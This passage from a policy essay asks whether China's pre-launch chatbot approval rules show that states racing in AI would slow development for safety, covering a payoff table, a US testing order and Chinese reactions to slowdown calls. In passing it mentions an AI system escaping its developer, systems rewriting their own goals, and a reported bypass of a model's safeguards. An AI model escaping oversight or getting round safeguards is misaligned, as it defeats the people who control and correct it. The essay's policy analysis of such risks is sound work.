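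Singer and Sheehan connect the delay to the push for growth after ChatGPT. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University similarly told The New York Times that China doesn't want strict laws to weaken companies' incentive to innovate. This is probably part of the explanation, but a general law need not be strict. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) describes a proposal that would support AI with state funding and favorable financial policies. Ministries may also disagree about who should be in charge. Without a general law, the CAC can keep changing its rules quickly through measures and standards, which helps it keep control and also suits companies that want to move fast.

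### What Beijing kept

Regulators expanded the list of banned political content in the same revision that removed the profiling ban and the guarantee of accurate answers. The April draft already prohibited subversion, separatism and attacks on the socialist system. The July text added content that endangers national interests or harms the nation's image, and it applied the bans to users as well as providers.

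Beijing also kept political testing before launch. Article 17 of the final text omits the draft's word "before", but Bit Wise's sources described several rounds of official testing in 2024, when the pressure to catch up with the United States was still strong. In the interview that covered cheaper filings, Zhuang also promised to safeguard "ideological security". The 2025 standard kept the refusal test and its 95 percent pass mark.

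Beijing therefore seems to rank political control first, growth second, and privacy and accuracy lower, at least for public chatbots. Privacy and accuracy rank lower because regulators weakened the rules on both to help the industry. They have since strengthened some protections, most notably for users of companion services.

It is much less certain that Beijing would still put political control first if that threatened model development. In 2023, officials kept the political review even though it delayed launches by months, but companies could keep training models in the meantime. They backed down on the draft's rule about training data, which would have slowed training.

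## Does the case show that states will slow AI for safety?

The filing rules show that a government competing in AI can accept delays of a few months to product launches. They are weak evidence that a government would accept delays for safety, because China's aim was political control and the delays did little to hurt its position in the competition with the United States.

The more hopeful argument runs as follows:

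1. China put a government check between finished chatbots and the public.
2. The check cost companies time.
3. Officials knew it would, and kept it.
4. So a state in an AI race can restrain itself.
5. A state that does this for political control might also do it for safety.

The argument matters because many Americans assume that China will never slow down. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews with experts, begins with reasoning common in discussions of AI safety: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. If China has already held back its own companies, the claim that it won't slow down is weaker.

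### How far the argument holds

China's filing and approval rules are a real check, but they apply only to public launches, so the case doesn't show whether a state would hold back training.

The check also delayed releases. Approval determined when several chatbots launched in August 2023, and some companies later waited months. The check probably delayed progress on the best Chinese models far less, perhaps hardly at all, because companies could keep training while they waited. If so, the government has shown little willingness to slow AI development.

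Officials almost certainly expected the rules to cause some delay, though nobody outside the government knows how much. They kept political testing after the waits of 2023 but dropped the draft rules' requirement that training data be truthful, so they may tolerate delay only up to about the point where it starts to affect the models themselves.

China's filing and approval rules show that a state in a race can accept some delay, which few people would deny if pressed. The more serious claim is that governments won't slow the work that decides who leads. China hasn't tried to slow that work, so the case doesn't refute this claim.

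The weakest part of the argument is the step from political control to safety. The Communist Party treats control of information as nearly essential to its survival, and it's not clear that it sees preventing biological weapons or runaway AI the same way. China's own record is also more direct evidence than the analogy. By 2026 it had a working approval system and its officials spoke openly about loss of control, but no published rule required a test for severe risks as a condition of filing. Adding such a test would have been much easier than building the system. The omission may not last, since it is partly due to a shortage of expertise and official concern is fairly recent.

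### An illustration with numbers

The main objection is that political control and safety give a state different incentives, even if both require the same delay.

Suppose a state loses 3 units by delaying but removes a domestic political harm of 5 units. The state gains 2 units by delaying, whatever its rival does.

Suppose two states share a danger with an expected harm of 5 units to each, and each state's delay halves the danger for both. A state that delays alone reduces its own expected harm by 2.5 but loses 3 from the delay, leaving it 0.5 worse off. If both delay, the expected harm to each falls to 1.25. Each state then avoids 3.75 in harm and loses 3 from its delay, so it is 0.75 better off than if neither had delayed.

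The table gives one state's total loss, counting both the harm and the cost of delay.

| | Political harm at home | Shared danger, rival doesn't delay | Shared danger, rival delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| State doesn't delay | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| State delays | 3 | 5.5 | 4.25 |

When the danger is shared, the state does better by not delaying, whatever its rival does. Its rival faces the same choice, so neither delays and each loses 5, although each would lose only 4.25 if both delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. China's political checks didn't pose that problem, because Beijing could get the benefit without Washington's cooperation.

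The result depends on how much a state loses by delaying. If it lost 2 instead of 3, it would gain by acting alone to reduce the shared danger, and if it lost 1, it would gain even when its rival had already delayed. The Chinese case is better evidence about the size of this loss than about motives. It suggests that a check before launch can set a country back only a little at the frontier, which makes it more plausible that a government would adopt one without waiting for an agreement.

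A government that expects the winner to take everything will estimate its loss from delay at far more than 3. In Thompson's interviews, Sheehan accepts that the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that the first country to build superhuman AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance over its rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that losing to China would be the end because a superintelligent AI could disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. According to Sheehan, nuclear security specialists find this very hard to believe. If they are right, governments are overestimating how much they would lose from a short delay.

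### Severe harms that fall at home

One reply to this objection is that some severe harms fall mainly on the country that releases the model. In the illustration, a state gains from delaying alone if the delay removes more than 60 percent of the danger it faces. Political harm easily meets that condition, and some kinds of severe harm may meet it too.

The risk of cyberattacks is probably the strongest safety reason for a state to delay a model's release. If an American company has the model that is best at finding software flaws, a delay gives American hospitals and banks time to fix those flaws before criminals get the same tool. The protection is temporary because open models soon catch up at hacking, but a few months could be enough to repair the most important systems.

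The reply is much weaker for pandemics and loss of control, because a country that delayed its own models would still be exposed to risks from other countries' models. A pathogen made with a foreign model would cross borders, and an AI system that escaped its developer might too.

China's rule on companion chatbots fits the reply. The harm fell on Chinese users, and regulators acted without waiting for other countries. The party might view a large AI accident at home similarly, since a disaster that discredited the government would also threaten its control. Chinese leaders already mention AI safety alongside disaster relief and biosecurity, which suggests some of them see the connection.

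### The Chinese example in Washington

American writers have used China's rules to argue for regulation since before the Interim Measures were final. In the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued that fear of China was no reason to leave AI unregulated. They were answering people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in May had told the Senate that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry while China moved faster.

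They argued that China's language models were behind, by at least two or three years according to Chinese researchers they had spoken to, and that Chinese developers already worked under much stricter rules. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The article said the rules might be a "real impediment" to Chinese companies.

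The estimate of the gap is out of date, since the best Chinese models now trail by months. Yet Sheehan reached much the same conclusion in 2026 from nearly the opposite fact, that China had largely caught up while regulating heavily. The two arguments are compatible, because Toner, Xiao and Ding were responding to a fear that China would surge ahead, and Sheehan to a fear that rules cripple an industry. But a conclusion that holds whether China is weak or strong needs some account of what would refute it. The clearest refutation would be a country slowing its own training and then losing its lead, which nobody has yet seen.

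Toner, Xiao and Ding made another point that has held up better. They expected Chinese developers to slow if innovation slowed elsewhere, comparing them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. If that is still partly true, an American delay would also delay China somewhat, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. The effect would be smaller now that Chinese laboratories do more original work.

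David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, takes the other side. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he put the American lead over China at six to nine months in June 2026 and said that "every month counts". He warned against an "FDA for AI", a reference to the American agency that decides whether new medicines can go on sale.

A wait before release doesn't normally delay training, so Sacks's arithmetic applies much better to a rule that does. If each month of testing did delay progress by a month, then by these figures a one-month test would use up 11 to 17 percent of the lead, and a three-month test between a third and a half.

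China already has something closer to an FDA for chatbots than the United States has. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sacks, who in January 2025 praised Trump for rescinding President Biden's AI order, saying it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". By then, China had required security assessments for almost a year and a half. That weakens his complaint that the order was unfair to American companies, but Sacks could fairly answer that China's approval system examines political speech and leaves the most competitive work alone.

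### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by crediting America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". But the order also sets up voluntary government testing, focused mainly on cyberattacks.

According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability. The test result determines which models count as "covered". Developers of covered models can give the government early access. Sheehan describes this as testing thirty days before public release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, states more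 precisely that the government gets up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, who use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump canceled that draft, citing the lead over China. The resulting order is a small but real example of a government in a race accepting a check for safety, though fear of a rival shrank that check by two-thirds. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly rules out licensing or permit requirements, so on paper a company can refuse the check and still launch.

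Companies had less freedom in practice. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported in July that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had both received nods from the government before wide release, following threats of export controls and negotiations with several agencies. In June the government had imposed such controls on Anthropic after Amazon reported a way around a model's safeguards. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. Altman called the process productive, but OpenAI has reason to be polite because it will need the government's goodwill again.

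The Chinese military commentator 王大宁 (2026) argued in *美发布新版人工智能行政令* that the American order's soft constraints could become firm standards once the government had settled how to certify models. China's filing requirement became an approval requirement in much the same way. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished its framework by early August but had disclosed nothing about its contents, so outsiders can't easily judge how much delay it causes.

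The American episode is better evidence than China's filing rules that a state will slow a release for safety. The danger was severe, and the government acted without a matching promise from Beijing. The episode also fits the idea that states act alone when the harm would fall at home, because the order is meant to protect American networks. It is weak evidence of how states would respond to dangers that only joint action could reduce.

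### How China answered calls for a slowdown

Chinese officials got a chance to say whether they would also slow down when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. It called for slowing the development of new models, an idea that Altman and Elon Musk supported. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models, so that the United States would have enough of a lead to slow down safely.

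China's Foreign Ministry responded with hostility but said little about slowing down. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. The Chinese version, reported by Yicai, refers to spreading "threat narratives" and presents the question as one about American companies calling China's AI a threat. Guo was evidently objecting at least as much to that label as to the proposal.

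The next day, Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify and asked about biological weapons. The reply, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, was milder. Guo called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and said China took the risks of AI seriously, but he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown and didn't mention biological weapons. He named only one document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is guidance. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that Guo wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and said no single country or company could solve the problem alone.

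State media were blunter. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script". In another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." That is a fair description of the prisoner's dilemma, and it gives China a reason to distrust any slowdown it can't verify, especially one proposed by the side that is ahead.

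Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that these reactions were mostly about how Amodei had described China. Their best evidence comes from earlier that summer, when Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slowing down. Some mainstream Chinese media covered this, but the statements drew no official response. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay also got far more attention than anything before it.

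Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese technologists and policy experts more often doubted the idea of a slowdown than rejected it. Some distrusted the American companies' motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. A few influential people told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as a response. Private remarks are hard to weigh, but several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong had already backed the 2023 open letter for a pause on models more advanced than GPT-4, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Official language also leaves some room for pacing, with one statement collected by MIRI calling for humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

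Some of China's senior advisers have since publicly rejected a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao made an exception for systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he said restrictions should target. Those are among the systems that worry Amodei most, so he and Gao disagree less than the quotation suggests.

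To apply Gao's exception, regulators would need to identify such systems in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, regulators would have to test models before release, and perhaps during training, to enforce even Gao's narrow restriction.

Another panelist, Gong Ke, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI and offered civil aviation as a model for combining strict safety rules with innovation. But manufacturers must wait for regulators to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, so the comparison supports a check before launch more than it supports leaving the pace to the market.

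Neither Gao nor Gong decides policy, and both favored safety cooperation with the United States. In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a way to notify each other of incidents, but the status of both was unclear by December. Gong proposed that the governments start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident. That would be a modest step, but two states can't escape a prisoner's dilemma unless each can find out what the other is doing.

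### Profit and rivalry

If profit drives AI racing, a government with enough power over companies should be able to slow it. China seems a good place to test this, since most of its leading developers are private. Six of the eight developers approved in August 2023 were companies, and the other two were research institutes. The state made them wait for access to their largest market, and they obeyed. Commercial pressure evidently didn't stop a strong state from delaying launches.

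Companion chatbots are an even clearer example. Regulators imposed rules that led several large companies to withdraw a popular product, but these chatbots mattered little to China's competition with the United States. Training frontier models matters much more, and Beijing has left it almost unrestricted. The contrast suggests that a powerful state can override companies' profit motives fairly easily but finds it much harder to set aside rivalry with another state.

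Another explanation for the contrast is that Chinese regulators may never have had a strong reason to limit private model training, since it doesn't threaten political control. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, as a state racing for human-level AI probably would, and that its national AI plan concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Indifference may therefore explain part of Beijing's restraint toward training, but not all of it, because fear of falling behind did influence the 2023 revision.

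Chinese companies may be more committed to the race than their government. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say their goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies take this goal more seriously than most people believe, but admitted to being an outlier. Chorzempa also said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to safety problems. If Chorzempa is right, Chinese laboratories have little reason to slow down for safety until their American rivals have shown them how, and their founders' ambition may matter as much as profit or national rivalry.

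Profit and rivalry also reinforce each other. Transformer traces how American companies have used the fear of China to oppose regulation, from Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018 to the campaign against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Some of the people making this argument surely believe it, but it also protects their revenue. Both motives appear in the June order. Industry officials wanted a shorter test and the president wanted to protect America's lead, but the final figure of 30 days doesn't show how much each contributed.

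Ma's claim that no company will slow down already looks too strong. Amodei and Altman both wrote in late November that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had hurt his company's competitive position. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security. Six weeks is short, and better security also protects a company's most valuable property from theft. But Anthropic did delay training, which China's filing rules have never required companies to do.
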